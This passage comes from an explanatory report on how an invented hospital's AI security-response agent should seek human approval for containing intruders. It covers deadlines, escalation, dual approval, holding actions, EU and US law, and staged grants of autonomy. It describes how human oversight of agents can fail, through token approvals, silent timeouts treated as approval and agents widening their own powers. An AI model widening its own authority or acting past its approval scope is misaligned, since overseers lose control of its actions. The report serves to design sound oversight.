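| Deadline | 03:16, when the request also goes to the on-call manager |

The source of each piece of evidence matters because the evidence may have been planted by an intruder. An intruder who controls the server can alter its log much more easily than the technician's answer by phone. Zhang and colleagues design their operator's screen to show evidence for and against the proposed action, along with competing actions and the projected cost of each. Ghanem suggests auditing past decisions for missing information, which would show the hospital whether its agent fills in all eight parts.

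The operator also needs more than two answers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) calls a choice between "allow" and "deny" the minimal design and describes products that offer intermediate options. The hospital's operator can approve, refuse, choose the alternative, or ask for more time. If she could only approve or refuse, she might isolate the server just to avoid leaving the attack running.

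The operator's approval should cover only what she saw. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running agents, gives the approver a review package that nobody can alter afterwards and allows the agent to act only within the approved scope. If the hospital's agent finds a second suspicious server while the operator is reading, it has to send a new request. The unaltered package also lets investigators later judge her decision by the evidence she had.

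### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Ghanem proposes that operators form a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation. He cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this kind of design reduced over-reliance on AI. He hypothesizes that it also helps people who review security software, but leaves this for others to test.

The hospital could show the operator the evidence first, ask her to choose "attack", "legitimate" or "can't tell", and show the proposed action only after she answers. Her judgement still wouldn't be fully independent, because she would know from getting a request at 3 a.m. that the software had flagged something as suspicious.

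The extra step takes time, but the earlier cost figures suggest it could be worthwhile for the server. If ten minutes' delay costs $50,000 when the attack is real, one extra minute costs about $5,000, or an average of $2,500 for an alert with an even chance of being real. A wrongful isolation costs $100,000, so the extra minute pays for itself if it lowers the share of false alarms she approves by at least five percentage points. For a laptop, where a wrongful isolation costs $200, the extra minute would almost never be worthwhile.

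### When two approvals are worth the delay

Some organisations require two people to approve a dangerous command. The US standards institute NIST includes this in its catalogue of security controls (reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*). NIST's main reason is to reduce the risk from insiders, and it suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. It also tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety depends on an immediate response. Tenable's *AC 3(2)* preserves firmer, earlier wording, under which organisations do not require two approvals in such cases.

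A second approver prevents some wrongful containments but also blocks some correct ones. The error-prone operator from the threshold calculation approves isolating the server in half of all false alarms and refuses in one real attack in ten. If a colleague has the same error rates and judges independently, both will approve isolation in only 25% of false alarms, but at least one will refuse it in 19% of real attacks. For an alert with an even chance of being real, the second approval raises the average cost from $72,530 to $80,310, even if the colleague answers instantly. It saves money only when the chance of a real attack is below about 38%. If both people see the same misleading recommendation, their mistakes will overlap and the second approval will prevent fewer wrongful isolations.

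Two approvals therefore suit actions that can wait and would do great harm if they were wrong. The hospital requires two to reset all 5,500 passwords, since a manager can usually join the decision within an hour. It requires only one to isolate the patient-record server during an attack. This is looser than SecODD, which requires two approvals for customer-facing services, because the hospital has only one operator awake at night.

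### Keeping the decision apart from the result

An approved action can still fail. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for schools and universities that stores the administrator's decision separately from the technical result. If an administrator approves a block and the firewall rejects it, the system records both "approved" and "failed". With only an "approved" status, the hospital's operator could believe that a server was isolated when it was still online.

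Fixed rules in this system set the severity of each alert and choose the playbook. Alerts then go down one of three routes:

- High risk: the system may act at once if its policy and safety checks allow.
- Medium risk: an administrator must approve the action first.
- Low risk: the address goes on a watchlist, and repeated activity can raise its risk level.

A small language model explains the alert but can't change the severity, choose the playbook or run a command. The system checks its list of protected addresses at the start and again just before it acts. Its firewall rules can expire automatically, and staff can reverse them.

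If the software stops halfway through an action, it compares its records with the firewall when it restarts. If it finds the expected rule, it closes the task without running the playbook again. Otherwise it moves the incident to a state called SAFETY_HOLD and waits for a person. This prevents the system from repeating an action whose outcome it can't establish, but doesn't restrain the attacker in the meantime.

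The system passed all 96 functional tests, including 30 on alerts at or near the boundaries between risk levels and ten on human approval. It also handled both interrupted actions correctly and processed 100 queued events in 14 seconds without duplicates. In a separate comparison of 30 runs, the rules and a fixed knowledge base produced a valid analysis every time. With the language model added, only 18 runs produced a valid analysis, runs took about 38 seconds longer on average, and every run needed automatic corrections. The model was small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so the comparison is weak evidence about larger models.

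These results show that the software follows its rules, but not whether the rules are good. Huynh and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves, used simulated alerts on one computer, and didn't measure wrongful responses or test the system with working administrators. They don't describe a test in which the administrator never answers.

The risk levels would also need changing before a hospital could use them. They measure how severe the alert is, so the most severe alerts can get the least human review. That may be reasonable for temporarily blocking an outside address, but the hospital would want the system to ask an operator before acting on a severe alert about the patient-record server.

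The language model also adds delay because it can analyse only one alert at a time. Eight medium-risk alerts took just over five minutes. At that pace, the explanation for the last of twelve simultaneous alerts would arrive after nearly eight minutes. The hospital should send the operator the facts immediately and add the explanation when it is ready.

### What products do when the deadline passes

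Many general designs for agents treat silence as a refusal. AARM recommends denying any request that nobody answers in time, while *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets the organisation choose between terminating the action and holding it. Denial is a sensible default for payments, because nothing happens until somebody agrees, but in containment it lets the attack continue.

If the primary approvers don't answer a request, Splunk's product passes it to secondary approvers and then to executives. If no one answers, the request expires and the action doesn't run. Splunk's *Configure the response times for service level agreements* gives a default deadline of 60 minutes for high-severity events. Each group gets the full 60 minutes, so a high-severity request could wait three hours before it expires. In CrowdStrike's data, the average criminal intruder reached a second system after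 29 minutes.

Microsoft's email security product waits for approval before it deletes suspicious messages or turns off forwarding to outside addresses. According to Microsoft's *Review and manage remediation actions in Office 365*, pending actions time out after a week. An intruder who had set up forwarding could receive copies of a doctor's mail all week.

Kaspersky's *Configuring manual approval of response actions* recommends manual approval for network isolation and actions on user accounts, but the setting is off by default. When customers turn it on, approvers have 60 minutes to respond unless the customer chooses another period. Customers can also delay the email notifying approvers of a request. A 20-minute delay, the example in the guide, would use a third of the default hour.

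An unanswered request can also lead to action by accident. *Creating a Playbook with Approval Links and Timeout Handling* (f3rz, 2025), written by a Google employee, explains how to stop an ignored approval link from halting a playbook. The unanswered step counts as failed, and the playbook skips it and continues. If the next step isolates a server, silence has the same effect as approval. A customer on the same forum asked *How to separate timeout and decline flows in approval links*. The distinction matters because an operator who declines has usually looked at the evidence, while one who doesn't answer may be away.

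### No answer at 3 a.m.

Sophos (2026) reports that 88% of ransomware deployments in its cases happened outside business hours. Help Net Security's *Ransomware activity peaks outside business hours* (2026) gives the basis as 661 cases from 70 countries. A 40-hour working week leaves 76% of all hours outside it, so an even spread would already put 76% of deployments there. The reported figure still implies about 2.3 times as many deployments per hour as during working hours, at times when fewer people can answer a request.

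Suppose at 03:00 the hospital's agent sees a technician's account log in to the patient-record server from a new country. The agent ends the session at once, since this affects one person, who can log in again. But a program the account started is still renaming files. At 03:01 the agent asks to isolate the server, with a deadline of 03:16. The operator is helping a ward with another problem and doesn't see the request until 03:41.

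If the program is ransomware, it damages 100 patient files a minute. The agent can also take a holding action at 03:01 by blocking the server's outside connections, which cuts the damage to 20 files a minute. The wards keep access to their records, but results from an outside laboratory stop arriving. The table assumes that whoever answers judges correctly and, if the attack is real, isolates the server at once. The first three rows include no holding action.

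| Default at 03:16 | If it is ransomware | If it is approved maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| The agent isolates the server | 1,500 files damaged | Every ward loses its records for 90 minutes |
| The request expires, and the operator finds it at 03:41 | 4,000 files damaged | No harm |
| The on-call manager gets the request and answers at 03:26 | 2,500 files damaged | No harm |
| The holding action stays until the operator answers at 03:41 | 800 files damaged | No laboratory results for 40 minutes |
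| The holding action stays, and the manager answers at 03:26 | 500 files damaged | No laboratory results for 25 minutes |

In every row, real ransomware also costs the wards 90 minutes without records, because somebody eventually isolates the server.

The last row is the best choice for this hospital. Isolating the server automatically at 03:16, with the holding action in place until then, would limit the damage to 300 files, but it would also take every ward offline for 90 minutes if the technician were only doing maintenance. The hospital can limit the damage equally without that risk by calling the manager after five minutes instead of 15, because if she again takes ten minutes to answer, a person decides at 03:16.

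This depends on the holding action working. Ransomware that needs no outside connection would keep damaging 100 files a minute, so the last row would be no better than the third. Before relying on the block, the hospital should test it against several kinds of attack and confirm that the wards stay connected.

Isolating the server after 15 minutes without an answer would also break the hospital's rule that this action never runs without an operator's approval. An intruder could trigger the isolation by flooding the operator with false alarms until the deadline passed.

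Other actions may need a different default. If the agent asks before isolating a staff laptop, and its only reason for asking is that the change calendar is out of date, it can go ahead after five minutes without an answer, since a mistake does little harm. If it asks to open a mailbox and no one answers, it should not open it.

Vendors' case reports are consistent with the invented figures but can't confirm them. In Darktrace's *Stop the clock*, the company's response software needed approval for each action, none came, and the ransomware attack ran to completion. Darktrace's *Stopped in its tracks* describes software that could act without approval. One second after detecting ransomware, it blocked unusual connections for five minutes, then quarantined the affected computer for 24 hours. The ransomware had encrypted only four files before the first block. Darktrace chose both cases to promote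 automatic response, and neither shows how often the software blocks legitimate work.

### Someone with the authority to answer

Passing a request to a second person helps only if that person can approve or refuse it. If the hospital's policy reserves server isolation for the head of IT, who is asleep, an operator who reads the request in time still can't approve it. The hospital should give both the operator and the on-call manager the authority and the login they need, and test this with an unannounced call at night. It should pass requests to the manager by phone, because an email probably won't wake her.

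Delegation can make the wait longer and approval harder to get. In Splunk's product, if an approver delegates a request to two colleagues, both must approve it for that to count as one vote, and either can veto it.

### Ending a holding action

A holding action can end too soon. Darktrace's *When reality diverges from the playbook* describes a ransomware attack on a healthcare organisation in January 2026. Darktrace's software blocked suspicious connections, which gave the organisation time to respond, but the attack continued once the blocks expired, and the software then took further action. A holding action should last longer than the slowest route to an answer, and someone should be warned before it ends. The invented hospital's block lasts an hour, and the manager gets a call after 45 minutes if nobody has decided.

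Containment can also last too long. Where staff have to release accounts by hand, as in Microsoft's suite, the night operator may forget to tell the day shift, and the pharmacist may stay locked out after everyone has agreed that her login was legitimate. A forgotten block on the record server could delay laboratory results all morning, and staff might start sending them through private email.

Automatic expiry solves this for a blocked internet address, which the agent can block again if the attack resumes. It is dangerous for a stolen account, because unlocking the account before staff have changed the password lets the intruder back in. When the time limit on an account lock runs out, the agent should keep the lock and send a new request. Each holding action should also have a named owner and appear on the list that the operator reviews with her replacement at the end of the shift.

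## What the law requires when software cuts someone off

The length of the pharmacist's lockout matters legally as well as practically. No single law covers automated containment. Data-protection law protects the person whose account the agent locks, AI law regulates the agent as a product, and cybersecurity law pushes organisations to contain attacks and report them quickly. The analysis below assumes the invented hospital is in an EU country.

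### When a lockout counts as an automated decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that the article applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has such an effect. The Court treats the article as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects.

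There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent.

Locking an account fits the Court's broad idea of a decision. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, says that even a simple if-then rule can qualify. Helbing adds that a decision must involve some evaluation of the person, which excludes a pure identity check such as comparing a fingerprint. Refusing a wrong password is therefore probably outside Article 22. The pharmacist's case is less clear, because the agent assessed her location and behaviour, and the GDPR's definition of profiling covers both. The hospital could reply that the agent was only checking whether she was the person at the keyboard. That argument is reasonable for software that detects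 stolen accounts, but it doesn't work for software that looks for disloyal staff.

The effect on the person is usually the hardest condition to judge. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. In guidelines from 2018, EU data-protection regulators also consider how long the effect lasts and whether the decision excludes or discriminates against someone. A suspension that costs an agency nurse two days' pay is much closer to a refused loan than a ten-minute interruption is. Repeated short lockouts of the same night workers might also add up to a significant effect.

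Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on how a decision affects the person it is about. If the agent locks out the only on-call pharmacist for half an hour, the harm falls mostly on patients, so Article 22 may not apply, and the lockout could be lawful under the GDPR even if it is a bad action to automate.

### An operator who always agrees

In SCHUFA, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The agency argued that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score was itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court also worried that if only the lender had made a decision, the woman could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender generally wouldn't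 have had one to give.

A member of staff could make a similar argument against the hospital. If the operator approves nearly every lock the agent proposes, the agent's score arguably decides the outcome. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), SCHUFA's score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about reliance on it. The operator's approval record could therefore become evidence.

The analogy is imperfect because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, while the hospital controls both the agent and the operator and can explain the whole process. The approval record also proves little without the agent's error rate, so the results of the hospital's test requests would be better evidence. EU regulators ask for meaningful oversight "rather than just a token gesture" (quoted in Laux, 2023, *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*). An operator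 who approves a lock after four seconds would struggle to meet that standard.

### Security as a legal reason, and where it stops

The hospital also needs a legal basis for using personal data. Recital 49, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the GDPR's articles, covers processing "strictly necessary and proportionate" for network and information security, as quoted in activeMind.legal's *Recital 49*. Such processing is a legitimate interest under the rest of the recital, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, and the examples given include preventing unauthorised access and stopping malicious code. Checking the pharmacist's login records and ending a suspicious session fit this description well.

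However, a recital only helps to interpret the law. The hospital must still weigh its interest against the rights of staff. If the hospital is a public authority, it can't rely on legitimate interest for its public tasks, and would have to rely on a legal obligation or the public task itself. Health data needs a further justification under Article 9, which doesn't list legitimate interest.

Recital 49 doesn't create an exception to Article 22 either. Recital 71 comes closer, since it mentions automated decisions that "ensure the security and reliability of a service", but only where EU or national law expressly authorises them. A general duty to secure computer systems probably isn't enough, because the authorising law must also contain safeguards for the person. The contract exception would also be hard to use, since the hospital would have to show that it couldn't run the employment relationship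 without leaving the decision to software. Consent is weaker still, because employees can seldom refuse their employer freely.

The hospital is therefore safest if a person actually decides any lockout with significant effects. If it relies on the contract or consent exception instead, the employee must at least be able to explain her side, contest the result and get a person to intervene.

Article 5 also requires data minimisation, so the hospital may use only data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for its purpose. The replay test described earlier, in which staff rerun an incident without mailbox access, would give direct evidence of what the agent needs.

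### Explaining a lockout to the person affected

When Article 22 applies, the person is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), a case in which a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit too poor. According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the organisation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that she can understand which data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, but the organisation could explain how different data would have changed the result.

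The hospital could give the pharmacist a good, short explanation by telling her that the software locked her account because somebody used it from a new country and the account then contacted more than twenty computers in five minutes, and that the foreign login alone would not have led to a lock. This explanation is easy to produce when the agent follows fixed rules. If the agent uses a language model, the hospital should base its answer on the data the agent fetched and the checks that ran, not on the agent's own explanation.

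The hospital might not want to reveal the figure of twenty, because an intruder could stop at nineteen. Under the ruling, an organisation that thinks an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the regulator or court, which then balances the interests. The Court also rejected national rules that generally exclude access when trade secrets are at stake. It is arguable whether the same procedure covers detection thresholds. The hospital can probably describe the rule without the exact number, but refusing to give any explanation "for security reasons" would be risky.

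### The UK's looser rule

The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A UK organisation may now leave significant decisions to software on most legal bases, provided that it informs the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. These rules apply to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", so a token approval doesn't exempt a decision from them either.

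A UK hospital could therefore justify an automatic two-day suspension more easily than an EU one, as long as the employee could quickly reach someone who could reverse it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR and relaxing the regulation's deadline for reporting data breaches, so an organisation should check both before relying on them.

### Is a response agent a high-risk AI system?

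The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. The Act may not cover an agent that follows only rules written by people, because it defines AI systems as ones that infer how to produce their outputs. Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply to such an agent. Trained policies and language models are much more clearly AI systems, and an agent built on them could qualify as high-risk in several ways.

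One ground for classifying an AI system as high-risk is its use in critical infrastructure. Annex III of the Act covers AI used as a safety component in six settings, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Hospitals aren't on the list. Recital 55 also excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from the meaning of "safety component". McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines follow this recital. An ordinary response agent is therefore very unlikely to be high-risk on this ground, even at a power company. The exclusion wouldn't cover a product that also regulates pressure in a water main, because that product isn't solely for cybersecurity.

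The position differs for AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. Open Legal Blog Archive (2026) reports that the draft guidelines identify cybersecurity AI in these products as potentially in scope. Software built into an infusion pump to block attacks might qualify if its failure could endanger a patient. The hospital's general-purpose agent, bought separately to watch laptops and accounts, is much less likely to qualify.

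A response agent could more plausibly fall under Annex III as a tool for monitoring staff. The annex, as quoted in SafeguardsAI's *EU AI Act Compliance Guide*, includes AI intended to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers. Such an agent tracks what accounts do all day, and McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* finds that the Commission reads the employment category broadly. But software that looks for intruders isn't meant to judge how well a pharmacist works. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* identifies material influence on employment decisions as the key issue. On that reading, the category probably covers an agent that ranks staff by "insider risk" for their managers, but not one that locks stolen accounts.

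A product's classification can change even if its code doesn't, because it depends on the purpose its provider intends, as set out in material such as the instructions. If the hospital started using the agent's alerts to discipline staff, it could change that purpose and take on the provider's much heavier duties under Article 25.

Adding a human operator doesn't change a system's classification, because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat human oversight as a duty that follows from high-risk status. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, but a system that recommends what to do in a specific case does more than prepare. Profiling also rules out the exemption, and Faegre Drinker (2026) gives monitoring tools that score behaviour as an example. A vendor can't avoid the rules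 by dividing the work between a detector, a summariser and a reporting tool, because the Commission would judge linked agents together if their joint purpose is high-risk.

This analysis rests partly on draft guidelines. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines will remain non-binding even in final form, and only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

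### What Articles 14 and 26 would demand

If the agent were high-risk, Article 14 would require its provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They would need to be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. A stop button alone wouldn't be enough for a response agent, because halting it halfway through an isolation could leave a server cut off from its monitoring system but still connected to the intruder.

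Article 26 applies to the hospital as the deployer, the organisation using the agent. The hospital would have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the agent, and keep its logs for at least six months. It would also have to tell workers and their representatives before using the agent at work. The people assigned to oversee the agent need competence, training, authority and support.

Laux complained that the Commission's original proposal required effective oversight but gave little guidance on how to achieve it. The adopted Act has the same weakness, since it sets no maximum number of requests per operator and no acceptable error rate. Even a very well-trained operator can't oversee twelve decisions that arrive within a minute, so the hospital would need its own figures on delay and accuracy to show that her oversight works.

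These duties don't apply yet. The AI Omnibus amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI inside regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that the amendments clarify a grace period for systems already on the market. The delay doesn't affect the GDPR, which already applies to the hospital's lockouts.

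### Duties to contain and report quickly

Other laws create pressure in the opposite direction. NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, covers larger healthcare providers and requires proportionate measures for handling incidents and keeping services running. Its deadlines apply to reporting, not containment, and it doesn't require software to act alone. An organisation must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification.

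A wrongful containment could trigger these duties. NIS2 defines an incident by its effect on data and services, including their availability, and doesn't require an attacker. If the agent isolates the patient-record server by mistake and every ward loses its records for 90 minutes, the hospital may have to report the outage even though its own security software caused it. The GDPR may also require a report, normally within 72 hours, because losing access to personal data can count as a breach. Whether a brief mistaken isolation must be reported depends on the facts.

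It can also be unclear when the hospital became "aware". The agent raised its alert at 02:14, but the operator might not read it until 02:41. The cautious choice is to count from 02:14, which makes the 24-hour deadline only 27 minutes earlier.

DORA, the EU's regulation for banks and other financial firms, is more explicit about automation. Its list of suitable network protections includes, as an option, automated mechanisms that isolate affected systems during an attack. Firms must report an incident within four hours of classifying it as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. DORA doesn't apply to the hospital, but it shows that EU lawmakers accept automatic isolation in principle.

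Official guidance, including the NIST guide by Nelson and colleagues described earlier, is cautious about automation but doesn't oppose it. In 2025, CISA and Australia's cyber agency published guidance on software that coordinates responses. It warns that the software must act on real incidents without disrupting normal activity, and doesn't treat the software as a replacement for human responders.

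That December, CISA and partner agencies also issued principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies call for human oversight and for ways to fail safely when the AI goes wrong. The hospital's ventilation controls and drug cabinets raise the same concern, since a network command to them can have a physical effect. None of this guidance binds the hospital, but ignoring it would make a bad outcome harder to defend.

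### The United States

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) notes that the US has no comprehensive federal privacy statute. The US also has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. Sector and state laws fill part of the gap. For a hospital, the most relevant is the security rule under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law. It requires procedures for responding to security incidents and for obtaining electronic health records in an emergency. An agent that could lock out every doctor, with no emergency way back in, would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

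Federal law generally lets an employer search messages stored on its own email system, though state law, contracts and union agreements can limit this. California has adopted rules on automated decisions about matters such as hiring, pay and suspension from work. These rules could apply if a business used security alerts to make employment decisions, but they don't obviously cover a temporary account lock.

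### Three actions at the hospital

The table applies EU law to three invented actions. Neither SCHUFA nor Dun & Bradstreet concerned a security lockout, so the last column lists questions those rulings leave open.

| Action | Fairly settled | Arguable | Left open by the two rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent resets a session, and the user is back within ten minutes | The hospital needs a legal basis and may use only necessary data | The effect is too small for Article 22 | Whether frequent resets of one person add up to a significant effect |
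| The agent suspends an account for two days | If the effect is significant and no person is meaningfully involved, the hospital needs an Article 22 exception | The effect is significant, especially if the person loses pay | Whether routine approval by the hospital's own operator counts as human involvement |
| The agent searches staff mailboxes | Data minimisation applies, and health data needs a further justification | A narrow search for one phishing message is proportionate | Whether a search can itself be a "decision" |

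The session reset is the easiest to automate because security is a strong reason for it, the reset reveals little, and the user recovers quickly. The hospital should still tell staff in its privacy notice that software resets sessions and give them a number to call.

The two-day suspension should have two steps. The agent can lock the account immediately but temporarily, and a person then decides within, say, an hour whether the lock should continue. That person needs the evidence, the authority to lift the lock and enough time to use both. If nobody reviews a Friday-night lock until Monday, a brief security measure becomes a two-day automated decision. Paying the employee for missed shifts would reduce the harm and weaken the argument that the effect was significant, but the decision would still be automated.

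For the mailbox search, Article 22 matters less than the rules on necessity and sensitive data. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the CJEU, held that the national courts had failed to protect the privacy of an employee whose employer monitored his private messages. The courts should have checked whether he had advance notice, how far the monitoring went, what reasons justified it and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

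Given those questions, the hospital could more easily justify a search for one known phishing message that returns only a list of recipients. It would struggle to justify letting a language model read 5,500 mailboxes for anything suspicious. The hospital would probably need a formal data-protection impact assessment before it gave the agent either power, and national employment law may add conditions. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say over technology capable of monitoring staff. The hospital has to complete that consultation before the agent goes live, because there won't be time for it during an attack.

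## Granting, recording and withdrawing the agent's authority

Once the hospital has consulted its staff, somebody has to decide what the agent may do alone and sign for that decision. Many organisations skip this step. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) cites a survey by the training company SANS in which 41% of organisations used generative AI for security work under a strict policy and 39% used it informally, with no policy. Without a written record, staff have to work out what their software may do from its settings and the memory of whoever installed it.

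### Who may grant authority

bfilar (2026) argues in *Trust, Then Autonomy* that the customer grants autonomy over time, on the basis of evidence, although vendors often advertise it as a product feature. The agent must not widen its own powers. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes a scheme in which moving to a higher level of autonomy for a skill requires evidence of competence at that skill and a person's recorded authorisation.

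The operator on duty is also the wrong person to ask to expand the agent's authority permanently, because at 3 a.m. she has the most to gain from a shorter queue. In the hypothetical hospital, she can raise a cap for one incident but can't make the change permanent. Zeltser says the security leader should own the record, as with any other security policy. The hospital also requires a senior clinician's signature for any action that could interrupt a ward, since the head of security can't judge how an hour without a drug cabinet would affect patients.

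Zheng and colleagues hold that an agent should never have more autonomy than the organisation is prepared to answer for. The person who signs therefore needs the power to suspend the agent and enough staff time to review it. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises assigning responsibility only where control exists. By that rule, a head of security who can't switch the agent off shouldn't be held responsible for it.

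### One row of the Security Autonomy Matrix

Zeltser's matrix, published in August 2026, is a table with one row for each security workflow in which an AI's mistakes would be costly or hard to reverse. One column names the workflow, and the other five hold decisions about it. In his summary for SANS, Zeltser describes five levels of autonomy:

- Manual: a person does all the work.
- Advisory: the AI recommends an action and a person carries it out.
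- Supervised: the AI carries out each action after a person approves it.
- Conditional: the AI acts within set limits and a person handles exceptions.
- Independent: the AI acts alone and a person audits it afterwards.

He considers the step from Supervised to Conditional the largest, because approval of each action ends there. The level applies to a kind of action, not to the whole agent, so one row can contain several levels. The table shows a complete row for the hospital, set out vertically. All its details are invented.

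| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Stopping an intruder who uses a stolen staff account |
| Autonomy | **Independent:** read login records and the rota. **Conditional:** lock an ordinary account in use on site, up to five in any 60 minutes; for night and foreign logins, pause the session and ask for a second proof of identity. **Supervised:** lock an account after a failed check at night or from abroad, lock the account of anyone on call, open messages. **Advisory:** reset all 5,500 passwords. |
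| Accountable person | The head of security, by name, and a named deputy |
| Gate | The operator approves every Supervised action and can unlock an account in five minutes. A person reviews each lock within an hour. |
| Residual risk | A legitimate user loses access, or an intruder triggers locks on purpose. The cap, the rota check and the second proof of identity limit the harm. |
| Reevaluation trigger | A lock on an on-call account without approval, 25 wrongful locks in a month, a new model, or a gap between groups above the audit limit. The row expires on 31 May 2027. |

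Zeltser sorts actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. Containment doesn't fit these classes well. Locking an account and adding a note to a ticket are both closest to writing, but they need very different levels. The hospital therefore uses its own list of actions and targets. It also records the software version and how a locked-out person can appeal, because the matrix has no column for either.

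A row has no effect until somebody enforces it, through the tool's permission settings or, where those fall short, a manual check. Jarmak warns that a review can record a rejection while the action remains possible. To rule this out, hospital staff use the agent's login to try a forbidden command on a test account and confirm that the system refuses it.

### Advice first, then small reversible actions

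*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber agency, ASD, and international partners, recommends deploying agents in steps and limiting them to low-risk tasks. It calls for human approval of actions where errors would have serious consequences. Its examples, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, include system resets and the deletion of critical records.

In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) set out a fuller sequence for agents that keep online services running. Staff first replay past incidents, then run the agent in shadow mode, the kind of advisory trial on live alerts described earlier. Next the agent takes actions that people approve, and finally it acts alone within narrow limits. The first action it takes should be frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. Evidence from one stage doesn't support claims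 about a later one.

Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems that use language models. Fourteen only gave advice, six investigated without changing anything, and two could change a live system. Neither of those two had evidence from a controlled comparison in production. The audit didn't cover security products, some of which already contain attacks on their own, but it suggests that buyers have little published evidence to draw on.

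Before the agent is given more authority, Zhao and colleagues would have reviewers establish what evidence supports its claims, which tools it can call and which of those make changes, how it expresses uncertainty, what confirms recovery or triggers a rollback, and which stage of testing supports the new authority. The hospital could limit the agent to giving advice for the first three months, then let it isolate staff laptops in one office building during working hours, when a technician is nearby. The hospital could later extend this authority to wards, and finally to nights, after a separate review each time.

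That review can become a formality. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) calls the move from catching errors to authorising changes "a bet" and proposes measuring how reviewers behave. If they approve promotions within seconds, never open the evidence and reject nothing for a quarter, the agent gains no more unattended powers of that kind.

### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the agent is wrong in a share r of the containments it proposes. If the cases are independent, the chance that n of them in a row are all correct is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which that chance falls to 5%:

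(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) ≈ −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so

r ≈ 3 / n

| Clean cases in a row | 95% upper bound on the wrongful rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Thirty cases without a mistake are compatible with an agent that is wrong one time in ten. Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases without a mistake. If one of the 300 is a mistake, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 1.6%, and the hospital would need about 474 cases in total, with no second mistake, to bring it back to 1%.

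The hospital has to set the number of cases in advance and keep every failure in the count. If staff restarted the count after each mistake, an agent that was wrong exactly 1% of the time would reach 300 correct cases in a row after about 1,900 cases on average.

A case here is a containment that the agent proposed and staff later investigated. Alerts on which the agent proposed nothing don't count, so the hospital also needs to know the share of real attacks that the agent caught, as in the simulations.

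A 1% limit isn't right for every action. On the earlier cost figures, isolating a staff laptop is worthwhile if more than 3% of the alerts are real. If 12 of 60 proposed isolations were responses to real attacks, the true share would probably lie between 12% and 32%, well above 3%. Sixty cases can therefore justify a trial with laptops, even though most of the isolations would be mistakes.

For the computers that control drug cabinets, clinicians might well insist on a limit of 1%. If the agent proposed five such isolations a month, reaching 300 cases would take five years, and the vendor would have replaced the model long before then. Jarmak proposes that authority grow one step at a time within a class of action, with a permanent minimum of human approval. Evidence wouldn't transfer between classes, so a clean record on laptops wouldn't shorten the five years.

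### Repeated and outdated cases

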